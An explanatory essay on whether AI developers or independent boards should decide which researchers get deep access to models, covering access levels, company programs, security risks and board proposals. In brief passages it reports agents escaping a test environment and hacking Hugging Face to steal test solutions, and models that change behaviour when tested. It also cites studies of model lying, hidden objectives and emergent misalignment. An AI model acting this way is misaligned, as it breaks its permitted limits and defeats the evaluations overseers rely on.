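# Who decides which researchers may study an AI model: the developer or an independent board

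## What it means to study a model, and who can permit it now

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The company that builds the model, called the developer, trains it by adjusting the weights until it predicts text or completes tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and examine its internal computations as it runs. Everyone else has to rely on the developer for access.

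Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then study those models without asking. Most of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and outsiders send prompts and receive replies through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program query another). To examine such a model more closely than a customer can, an outsider needs permission, which at present nearly always comes from the developer.

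### What each level of access can answer

Deep access means anything beyond what a paying user gets. It can include fine-tuning the model (training it further on one's own examples), viewing its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing a reply), or getting training records, a version without safeguards, or the weights themselves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access lets people send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the internals and fine-tune the model on custom data. White-box access lets researchers see and change all the activations, and retrain the model toward any target they specify. Most current outside evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

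The public service is enough for some questions, such as whether a model treats two groups differently. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into one of two classes) and had an automated auditor estimate how far each one's average prediction differed between two groups. Showing the auditor the classifier's internal layers cut its error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a gap that can run from 0 to 1. Allowing it more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was a reasonably large network. The gap is the difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. These were toy models with five input features each, but that reasoning doesn't depend on their size.

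Black-box access can also be deep access. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around the models. If an evaluator asks the public version for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have helped. The evaluator would learn much more by asking a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training. The evaluator still only types prompts and reads replies, but ordinary customers can't query that version.

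Researchers can also fine-tune a model to learn how further training changes it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure computer code and a matched copy on secure code, then asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and scored how well aligned the answers were. Alignment fell after the insecure-code training in all four models, which nobody could have discovered by chatting with the public versions.

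Access to a model's internals helps most where its outputs may mislead. In a second experiment, Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated a developer who cheated by answering a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance (0.50, where 1 is perfect detection), however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layers added roughly another 0.11. In their third experiment, they tried to detect lies told by four large language models with published weights. Detectors given only text and word probabilities reached 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. Detectors given a single hidden layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But the detectors had mostly learned to detect one kind of lie. On other kinds, even those with full access averaged 0.67, and for some lies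 more access made them worse.

The clearest example for white-box access is an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite. A team with the weights and training data uncovered an objective hidden in a model, and a team limited to the API did not.

No single level of access suits all research. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which drew on interviews with AI researchers, found that lack of access to relevant models often limits research, but that the access people need varies greatly by research area. Evaluators can also study a model better if they have information about its training data, its safeguards and the developer's own test results, and enough time to build new tests and rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues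 point out that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

### Who asks

Three groups want deep access, and they want it for different reasons.

Outside researchers work for someone other than the developer and study a model for their own purposes. They may be academics interested in how models represent language, security specialists, or open critics of the company. They choose their research questions and generally want to publish.

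Evaluators are outside organizations that assess a model or a developer's safety practices and report a judgment. Some laws and standards call them auditors. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a nonprofit, METR, which tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Some evaluators now temporarily place staff, called embedded evaluators, inside a developer.

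Investigators start from an event, such as an accident, an attack or a legal claim, and try to establish what happened. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The company that supplied the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data. The firm can review its logs and prompts but can't inspect the model. An outside regulator can see only what the assistant did. To learn more, it needs the supplier's cooperation, and there is no standard procedure for that. The three may reach different conclusions about the same incident, with different degrees of confidence.

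In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the solutions to a test. METR said an independent investigation of such incidents would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and that they could not query the main model involved, although METR had asked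 for that access.

Investigators in a lawsuit have a stronger claim to access than outside researchers, because a judge can order the developer to hand over material. An outside researcher can't get such an order just by having a good research question. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of its models' output in the copyright case that newspapers and authors brought against it.

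### Five decisions inside "access"

People argue about "access" as if it were one thing that a developer grants or refuses. It contains at least five decisions, which different parties could in principle make:

1. Who gets in?
2. What may they see and do?
3. On what terms, and at whose cost?
4. Who controls what they publish?
5. Who can end the arrangement?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) proposes a test of independence that few arrangements with developers would pass. Evaluators must be able to choose what to examine without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue their work from one model release to the next, and test aggressively without risking their access.

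Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs that give researchers free use of their models. Anthropic gives priority to safety topics it considers important and reserves the right to reject an application for any reason, without explanation, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). The company says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. That is a fair reason not to send individual replies, but it doesn't explain why the grounds for refusal should be unlimited. OpenAI considers applications four times a year, and its reviewers check that the applicant is genuine and that the proposal fits the company's research priorities, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants rejected by either company can still buy its ordinary service, so these programs mainly decide who gets a subsidy.

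Both programs cover only publicly available models. Anthropic reserves its nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which researchers cannot apply for through the program. Evaluators sometimes get much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, along with nonpublic information on how their staff used and monitored AI.

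The usual grant is $1,000 of credit at Anthropic and up to $1,000 at OpenAI. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues treat such credits as giving an evaluator only partial control over its resources, because the provider can withdraw them, but they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. Both companies also hold researchers to the same usage policy as everyone else, so trying to make a model misbehave for research can look like a violation. Anthropic allows exemptions, and a researcher who already collaborates closely with an employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. A researcher who knows nobody at the company has no equivalent, apart from a bug bounty program for people who study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

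At least one evaluator, METR, now has better terms for publishing its findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. In the 2026 pilot, the four companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could require redaction of any nonpublic information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the report only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public.

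The power to end access gets less attention than the others but may matter as much. Any of the four companies could have left METR's pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. A researcher whose account OpenAI suspends by mistake can appeal, but only to OpenAI. Sometimes a developer removes a whole level of access. The insecure-code experiment could include GPT-4.1 because OpenAI used to sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers. In May 2026 OpenAI told them it was phasing out the service. According to its *Deprecations*, organizations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model have been unable to start new training jobs since July 2, and the remaining active customers will lose that ability on January 6, 2027. A newcomer who wants to check the GPT-4.1 result can no longer do so through that service. Retired models are even harder to check, since the developer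 may be the only one with a copy.

In all of these arrangements, the developer makes the five decisions by default. A contract can shift one or two of them, as METR's agreement did with approval of the final report, and a court or a statute can shift more. Without a court ruling or a statute, an outsider who dislikes the terms can only decline them.

### Who else could decide

A developer that chooses who may study its model has a conflict of interest, because it gains from favorable findings and can lose a great deal from damaging ones. This matters even if the developer acts in good faith, since researchers who hope to be invited back have their own reasons to be careful about criticizing it.

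There are three main proposals for handling researchers' access to models. One leaves the choice with the developer, which knows the system best and answers for what happens if the weights leak. Another gives the choice to an independent board, which is outside the developer's control and admits people under published criteria. The third avoids the question of permission by offering a safe harbor, a promise or rule that good-faith research under set conditions won't lead to a lawsuit or a suspended account. A safe harbor protects people who study the public service but doesn't by itself give anyone deep access.

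Independent boards for AI models hardly exist yet, so evidence on how they behave has to come from other fields. Genomic data and government records are useful comparisons. Both are sensitive, and their holders (whoever possesses the thing to be studied) have interests of their own. For example, a research project may want to publish first, or a ministry may not want its failures counted. In both fields, committees and accrediting bodies have spent years approving and refusing real requests.

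Model weights can't be de-identified the way data about people can. Removing names and other personal details from data means that a leak does less harm, and the data, though never perfectly anonymous, is still worth studying. In the copyright case, OpenAI proposed to hand over 20 million chat logs stripped of private information, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A copy of the weights, however, is the whole working product, and if the developer strips out whatever makes it valuable or dangerous, the researcher is left studying a different model. The practical substitute is to keep the weights where they are and let researchers work on them through an API or on the developer's premises, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. But then the developer's own engineers have to set up and run the access, even when somebody else decides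 who should have it.

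## The case for letting the developer decide

A developer can close a researcher's account in seconds, but it can't recall a copy of the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, blame the leak, which Meta couldn't undo, on human and technical errors and inadequate protections.

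Developers' main argument for controlling access themselves is that it helps prevent misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic say this about restricting access to weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Someone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't see what anyone does with it.

### Secrets, liability, knowledge and speed

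Access to a model carries security risks even when it doesn't include the weights. In a Google-funded study, Hurel and colleagues, who work with the British defence and security think tank the Royal United Services Institute, consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI developers and evaluators. They then rated how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. Permission to read a model's internals carried a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals had the worst ratings overall, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw or remove the safeguards. Even ordinary prompting carried a high risk that someone would find a way around the safeguards.

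These ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Of the real incidents they list, only the LLaMA leak came from giving researchers access. In another, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets. In a third, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own model on OpenAI's outputs by sending large numbers of automated queries, which anyone with an ordinary account can do.

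A developer can also lose trade secrets without losing any files, because someone who learns how it trained its model, and on what data, may be able to help a competitor build a similar one. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for this kind of loss. The worry applies even to careful and honest evaluators, since an organization that examines several rival companies will know some of each company's secrets.

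Liability is another reason to let the developer decide. If a researcher leaks a model or uses it to cause harm, the victims and the press will go to the company first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary, lists managing potential liabilities as one reasonable ground for giving different users different levels of access. It seems unfair to hold a company responsible for the conduct of people it would have turned away.

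But liability also gives a company bad reasons to refuse access. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that leading developers withheld training data partly because of legal and reputational risks. The data might contain copyrighted work or illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse, and a researcher who found it could expose the company to a lawsuit or prosecution. Keeping researchers out protects the company, but no one else should want it to refuse access for that reason.

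The developer's staff also test the model with more visibility and context than any outsider has. They know which versions exist and what each safeguard does, so they are well placed to notice when a harmless-sounding request would reveal something dangerous. OpenAI's special access program for life science research depends on this kind of judgment. OpenAI says it reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. Its models then give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which could help with medicine or with weapons, but still block anything associated with weaponization. An independent board would have to get much of this technical knowledge from the developer.

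Finally, a developer can act quickly because nobody else has to agree. If a new model shows a worrying ability on Monday, the developer could have a trusted specialist testing it by Thursday. A board has to receive an application, find reviewers and meet, and by then the developer may have released the model or replaced it.

### Binding the company to a written procedure

All of these arguments allow for limits on the developer's discretion. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) proposed that the developer should decide but be required to follow published rules, which they called a responsible access policy.

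Kembery and Reed started from the safety frameworks in which leading developers describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. In these, developers recognized that a model's risk depends on who gets what kind of access, but they offered little procedure for deciding who should get it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed called such access decisions ad hoc, opaque and short of evidence.

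Under a responsible access policy, a company would test what its model can do under each style of access, since a model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once someone can fine-tune it. It would also assess the goals, skills, time and resources of the groups that might ask for access. Kembery and Reed suggest a grid with styles of access along one side and user groups along the other. The company would then commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing each style of access for each group.

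A university lab that wanted to fine-tune a model could look up the conditions before applying. If the evidence about risk was unclear, the developer might first offer the access through an API and closely monitor how people used it. It would be most cautious about access it could never take back, such as downloadable weights. It would also publish a summary of its policy that was precise enough for outsiders to notice when the developer broke its own rules.

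Kembery and Reed argue that too little access can delay safety research and so expose everyone to greater risks later. They therefore don't treat refusal as the safe default, and a company that followed their advice would have to weigh these risks each time it refused access.

Such a policy would make arbitrary refusals harder, but the company would still write the criteria and apply them. A rule that admitted only "established safety organizations" could be public, clear and consistently enforced, and still exclude most of the company's critics. Kembery and Reed recognize that incentives are a problem, and give the example of a company that opens up access to win customers even though this also helps malicious users. A company choosing its own examiners is tempted to do the opposite and give too little access to the people most likely to embarrass it. Kembery and Reed also warn that a badly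 implemented policy might weaken support for legislation without making access decisions any more responsible.

The proposal doesn't seem to have had much practical effect. In May 2026, a year and a half after it appeared, Hurel and colleagues still described access decisions as ad hoc, with inconsistent expectations about security.

### The programs companies run today

Developers' research programs show how they use their discretion when the stakes are low. Harrington and Vermeulen, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, surveyed six developers in 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. All but Google and Midjourney had programs that let researchers apply for subsidized API use. None of the six shared information about how people were using their models.

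Harrington and Vermeulen found the selection processes somewhat unclear. They argued that control over access let developers favor research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Their evidence came from public documents and interviews, which can show what the companies were free to do but not how often they rejected a good proposal because they disliked the likely result.

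Google now also has a program that gives academics API credits and higher rate limits (caps on how fast they can send queries), and it reserves the right to grant or remove them at its discretion, according to Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. The terms below are what the three companies had published as of mid-2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | People at universities and other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment topics the company considers high priority | Faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions |
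| What they receive | Up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for a year | $1,000 of API credit, rarely more | API credit and higher rate limits |
| When the company reviews applications | Every three months | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
| What a rejected applicant hears | An email after the review, with no promise of reasons | Nothing | No promise of reasons |
| Terms on publication | Applicants must read a separate sharing and publication policy | None in the program's rules | None in the program's rules |

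Applicants wait weeks or months for these subsidies. Someone who applies to OpenAI just after a quarterly review waits three months for the next one, and successful applicants then wait another four to six weeks for their credit. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen put OpenAI's whole review at four to six weeks. Anthropic's applicants wait at most five weeks for a review, but the company doesn't notify those it rejects. The subsidies are small, and a company might move much faster for a specialist it badly wanted, but an outside researcher with an ordinary application doesn't get that speed.

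The programs allow research on some awkward subjects. In its *Researcher Access Program application*, OpenAI asks for proposals on bias and on how people could misuse its systems. Its application portal also invites work on how the models function mechanistically and what their behavior reveals about their training. But OpenAI offers only API credit for that work, which pays for queries and doesn't let anyone look inside a model.

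OpenAI is much more generous to scientists who want to use its models than to those who want to study them. In July 2026 it announced free access for 100,000 academics through 2027, with each getting a year of roughly its $200-a-month service. The program is for faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have recently published in fields such as biology, mathematics and computer science, and meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a place, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. "Our strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention," the company told Axios. But when researchers propose to study OpenAI's own models, its reviewers check whether the proposal fits the company's priorities. Axios noted that the new program doesn't provide access to weights and training data, a central request from people who study AI.

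Companies can also change what researchers may do without consulting them. Google's page for researchers used to list fine-tuning Gemini, the company's main family of models, as the first thing they could do. By June 2026 the page no longer mentioned fine-tuning or a tool for seeing the probabilities behind the model's word choices, according to a copy kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes in technical documentation. Google may still offer both elsewhere, but it no longer advertises them to researchers. A responsible access policy would have required the company to say beforehand when it would withdraw a type of access, and from whom.

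Anthropic has a separate form for requesting API access to some retired models "in special cases", at the normal price. The company doesn't say which cases qualify.

The access that raises the serious security questions lies outside all three programs and is harder to apply for. Institutions that want OpenAI's special access for life sciences must already have a service agreement with the company and request an application through their account representative. Anthropic's research program offers no way to apply for its partnerships to test unreleased models. So the companies publish their most detailed rules for the access that matters least. An applicant for deep access often needs a contact at the company, and some researchers have complained of favoritism.

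### Does security require the company to choose?

Someone has to control deep access for security reasons, because otherwise a thief or a careless user would sooner or later get in. It doesn't follow that the developer has to pick the researchers. Meta itself chose who received LLaMA, and the weights still leaked. If it had kept the weights on its own servers and let the same people work there, none of them could have posted the files.

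Almost all of the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend work equally well whether the company, a board or a court approved the researcher. They recommend that researchers handle weights inside secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, with no way to export anything. They also recommend logging each session, requiring hardware security keys and having accounts expire automatically. Evaluators would screen their staff and agree by contract to destroy data afterwards.

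They also propose a division of labor that favors the company less than one might expect from a project Google paid for. They make developers responsible for the technical controls, which only developers can build. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for all of the contract terms and most of the procedures, including vetting the outside organizations. They leave one decision to the developer alone, which is approving who needs to know details that could help someone rebuild the model. They don't propose an independent board.

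Their wider recommendations are about getting developers, evaluators and policymakers to work from the same standards:

- Everyone should use the same terms for levels of access, and say which level each kind of evaluation needs.
- Evaluators should ask only for the access their work requires, and developers should build environments that provide it without giving away more.
- Both sides should agree in advance how to report a leak or a dangerous discovery.
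- Companies should share information about incidents, so that real evidence can gradually replace expert guesses about risk.

That last recommendation matters most for this dispute. Companies now ask outsiders to trust their account of how dangerous access is, and there is little public evidence to check it against. Hurel and colleagues argue that poorly understood risks hold evaluation back, because developers restrict access as a precaution and evaluators then lack what they need.

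RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May 2026 event said API access was no longer enough to evaluate advanced models, partly because some models recognize when someone is testing them and change their behavior. They thought evaluators might need to see a model's unedited reasoning and internal representations. They also stressed the danger to trade secrets and the risk of misuse. If good research requires deeper access, the security risks will increase, and so will the damage done by a biased choice of researchers.

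The developer's other arguments support only a limited role for it. Its knowledge of the system is a reason to consult it, and perhaps to let it object when it can point to a specific danger. But knowing how a model works doesn't make a company a good judge of which critics should have access to it. Hurel and colleagues themselves suggest that commercial pressure and the pace of development can give well-intentioned developers blind spots.

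In an emergency, such as when an engineer sees someone copying weights, the developer must be able to end the session without waiting for a committee. It can have that power without also choosing who starts a project, provided somebody else reviews the decision to end the session afterwards.

Liability is harder to answer. A board that admitted a researcher over the company's objection would be risking the company's money. The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing on who pays if something goes wrong, and Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers as one of the contract terms. But the public also suffers much of the harm if a dangerous model leaks, and it suffers if a flaw goes unnoticed because the company kept out the person who would have found it. If whoever bears the risk should have a say, the public should have one too.

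### When the government chooses

Taking the decision away from the developer doesn't guarantee that it will be fairer or more open, as events in the United States showed in the summer of 2026.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer, according to RUSI. Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported.

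Anthropic described these partners as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). An anonymous source told Reuters that there were more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500, in a report carried by Hiru News. The department gave neither the number of partners nor the criteria for choosing them, according to GovConWire.

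An executive order that President Trump had signed earlier in June set up a related process, in which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any trusted partner received them. A classified threshold would determine which models this covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by August the White House was saying it would keep the whole framework secret. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote that roughly 100 organizations had access and pointed out that the government had published no eligibility criteria. She called this an industrial policy without accountability and predicted that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate access.

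Anthropic had earlier made a comparable selection on its own. It limited a version called Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organizations, including the US government, after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Some of them kept that access after the June order. But Anthropic had also invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join the program and then told it that access was no longer possible, Techzine reported. An export rule excluded ENISA, regardless of its merits as a tester.

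Most of the organizations on these lists wanted to use the models to defend their own software, not to study how the models worked or to publish criticism of Anthropic. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a request to do either. But it shows that a public authority can select people as privately as a company does. Officials also have their own interests, and a national security agency may have little reason to admit a foreign academic or a critic of government policy.

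De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, and that some technical details of their tests should stay classified. But US export controls have for decades combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them. She argues that the government could treat AI models the same way. RUSI contrasts the American approach with that of the European Union, whose AI Office can already demand access to general-purpose models under a published law.

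De Mooy also wants developers to get a written explanation of any decision against them, and a right to appeal to a different authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't promise either to researchers whose applications they reject.

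## The case for an independent board

A right of appeal helps a rejected researcher only if someone other than the developer hears it. People who favor an independent board would have the board make the original decision too. Their argument holds even if every developer is honest, because a company that would rather not hear bad news can affect research without suppressing anything. It can admit examiners who are less likely to find problems. Examiners who hope to come back may soften their reports. And some researchers never ask their questions because they don't expect to get access.

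### How the choice of examiner affects the findings

Suppose a developer has room for four outside groups and many more apply. It will probably prefer groups it has worked with before, whose reports were measured and who caused little trouble. Those preferences are reasonable, but a group may have caused little trouble because it isn't very good at finding flaws, so the developer can end up with weak examiners without intending to.

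An example with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose the model has one serious flaw and there are many qualified groups. Half of them would each have a 0.6 probability of finding the flaw, and the other half 0.2. All of them work hard and report whatever they find.

Four groups drawn at random each have an average chance of 0.6 of missing the flaw (halfway between 0.4 for the better groups and 0.8 for the weaker ones). The probability that all four miss it is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so at least one finds it about 87% of the time. If the company picks four groups from the weaker half, the probability that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so at least one finds it only about 59% of the time. The company would need nine weaker groups to do about as well as four random ones.

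A finding of no flaw is also less reassuring when it comes from the weaker groups. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of the flaw should lower that to about 11% after four random groups find nothing, but only to about 29% after four weaker ones do. The public usually can't tell the two cases apart, because in both it sees four reputable groups that were free to publish and found no flaw.

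The developer's choice can also beat a random draw. If the developer knew which groups were best and invited four of them, they would find the flaw 97% of the time. So the example shows that whoever chooses the groups has a large influence on the result, but not that developers choose badly. Researchers have measured that influence in industries where companies pick their own auditors. The example assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. Groups with the same training and methods would tend to miss the same flaws, so inviting more of them would help less.

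*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the pressure on examiners to be lenient with the pressure on credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. Kalkar and colleagues see the same incentive wherever AI developers can shop around for an evaluator.

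Academic researchers who take no fees from developers can still depend on them for access. A lab that has built years of work on one company's models could lose a lot from a single refusal. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might put future access at risk. Even without a threat, a researcher might cut a speculative paragraph or choose a gentler title. No outsider would know, which makes the effect very hard to measure. A board would reduce the pressure because the developer would no longer decide who gets access next. Researchers might then try to please the board, but its members lose nothing when a study finds a flaw in a model.

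Questions that nobody asks are even harder to count. Some of the researchers whom Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* in 2023 had dropped whole lines of work. In seven of the twelve interviews, researchers brought up abilities that appeared only in the largest models. One example was keeping track of variables, as when a user tells a model to write x in place of some word from then on. The strongest closed models did this easily, while the models whose internals researchers could examine struggled. The researcher who gave the example wondered whether it was worth studying how a model did something it could barely do. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, but they still trail the best closed ones, so the newest abilities remain the hardest for outsiders to study.

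A list of rejected applications would omit these projects because nobody applied to do them. Developers' preference for work that fits their priorities further narrows the research agenda. Kalkar and colleagues object that evaluation already concentrates on the catastrophic risks that developers emphasize, at the expense of more common harms. Many people outside the companies also think catastrophic risks should come first, so this is partly a disagreement about values, which the companies being examined shouldn't get to settle.

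### Boards proposed for AI models

The earliest detailed proposal came from Stanford University. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) suggested a review board for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-3). A developer would announce which models were available and which areas of research it considered most critical. A researcher would then submit a two- or three-page proposal with the research question, the type of access and computing needed, and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal for scientific merit and importance, and could negotiate with the researcher over the type of access. The board's chairs would then recommend approval, rejection or delay.

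The developer would still make the final decision, but the wider community would know if it went against the board's advice. Liang and colleagues expected that the reviewers' discussion would sometimes change the developer's mind. Publicity constrains a company that cares what researchers think of it. But a company might still refuse a study if it expected the research to embarrass it more than the refusal would. The developer would also write the call for proposals, and a researcher whose question fell outside it might never apply.

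In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager suggested two arrangements. One was a board that would weigh each project's benefits against its drawbacks. It could sit inside the company but would be independent of the company's research activities. The other was a trusted outside organization that would mediate between developers and researchers, much like the Stanford board. Under either arrangement, researchers would get the minimum access their project needed, with more sensitive access reserved for those who were more trusted. Bucknall and Trager admitted that this raised hard questions about which researchers belong in which access tier and what counts as research. They also warned that an organization bringing rival developers together might break competition law, keep newcomers out of AI research or give the leading companies even more power.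 In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen also recommended an independently mediated access program.

Two proposals from 2026 concern evaluators, not outside researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Anyone moving between industry and auditing would have a cooling-off period.

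Kalkar and colleagues would leave developers much less control. They write about independent verification organizations (IVOs), evaluators that a public body designates or licenses. Several US states have begun to address IVOs in law. In their design, an oversight body, governmental or private, would decide which organizations qualified and for what kind of work. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would use the fund to hire an evaluator for each job, with advice from a committee on which companies had no vote. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't choose a replacement.

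Before testing began, the evaluator would write a plan stating its question, the exact version of the system, and the evidence it needed. The oversight body would check that these requests were proportionate. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the company still didn't provide the evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't get a clean report by withholding evidence.

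| Proposal | Who sits | Who pays | What it may order | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Members from universities, industry and civil society, including the developer | Left open | Nothing; it makes recommendations | The developer, in public view |
| *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* | A board separate from the company's research, or an outside organization | Left open | The minimum access a project needs | Left open |
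| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A nonprofit whose standards need government approval | Calls for alternatives to companies paying their own auditors | Loss of an auditor's accreditation | Companies may correct factual errors |
| Kalkar and colleagues | An oversight body, plus a fund administrator and its committee | Companies, through compulsory fees | Which evaluator does the work, and what access it gets | An arbitration authority on access; a panel of other evaluators on findings |

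An academic who wanted to study how a model represents grammar could apply under either of the older proposals, but the Stanford board can only advise, and developers don't have to join the other scheme. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal adds the power to compel developers, but only for evaluators on assigned jobs. The two approaches could be combined, with researchers applying as the Stanford group described and an arbitrator hearing the case if the developer refused. These are all still proposals, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the bodies in their design don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

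### Johnson & Johnson hands over the decision

The strongest corporate precedent comes from medicine. A drug company running a clinical trial collects detailed records on every patient, but the published paper usually gives only totals and averages. Outside researchers need the individual records to check the paper's conclusions or to ask new questions. The company holds those records, and it can lose a lot if someone finds that its drug is useless or dangerous.

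In 2014 the US company Johnson & Johnson agreed to let the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project decide who could use its trial data. The company sought an independent organization to help it comply with a set of data-sharing principles, according to a case study by the Future of Privacy Forum (2023). CenterWatch's *Janssen R&D launches novel trial data sharing agreement* reported that no company had previously let a completely independent third party decide every request for its clinical data.

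*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project reviews requests for data. Several clinical researchers at YODA review each proposal without knowing who wrote it or who is funding the work. They check that the purpose is scientific and that the requested data could answer the question. Johnson & Johnson, also without the applicant's name, reports whether the data are available in a usable form and whether its own staff are already doing a similar analysis. YODA then makes the decision and posts both assessments publicly.

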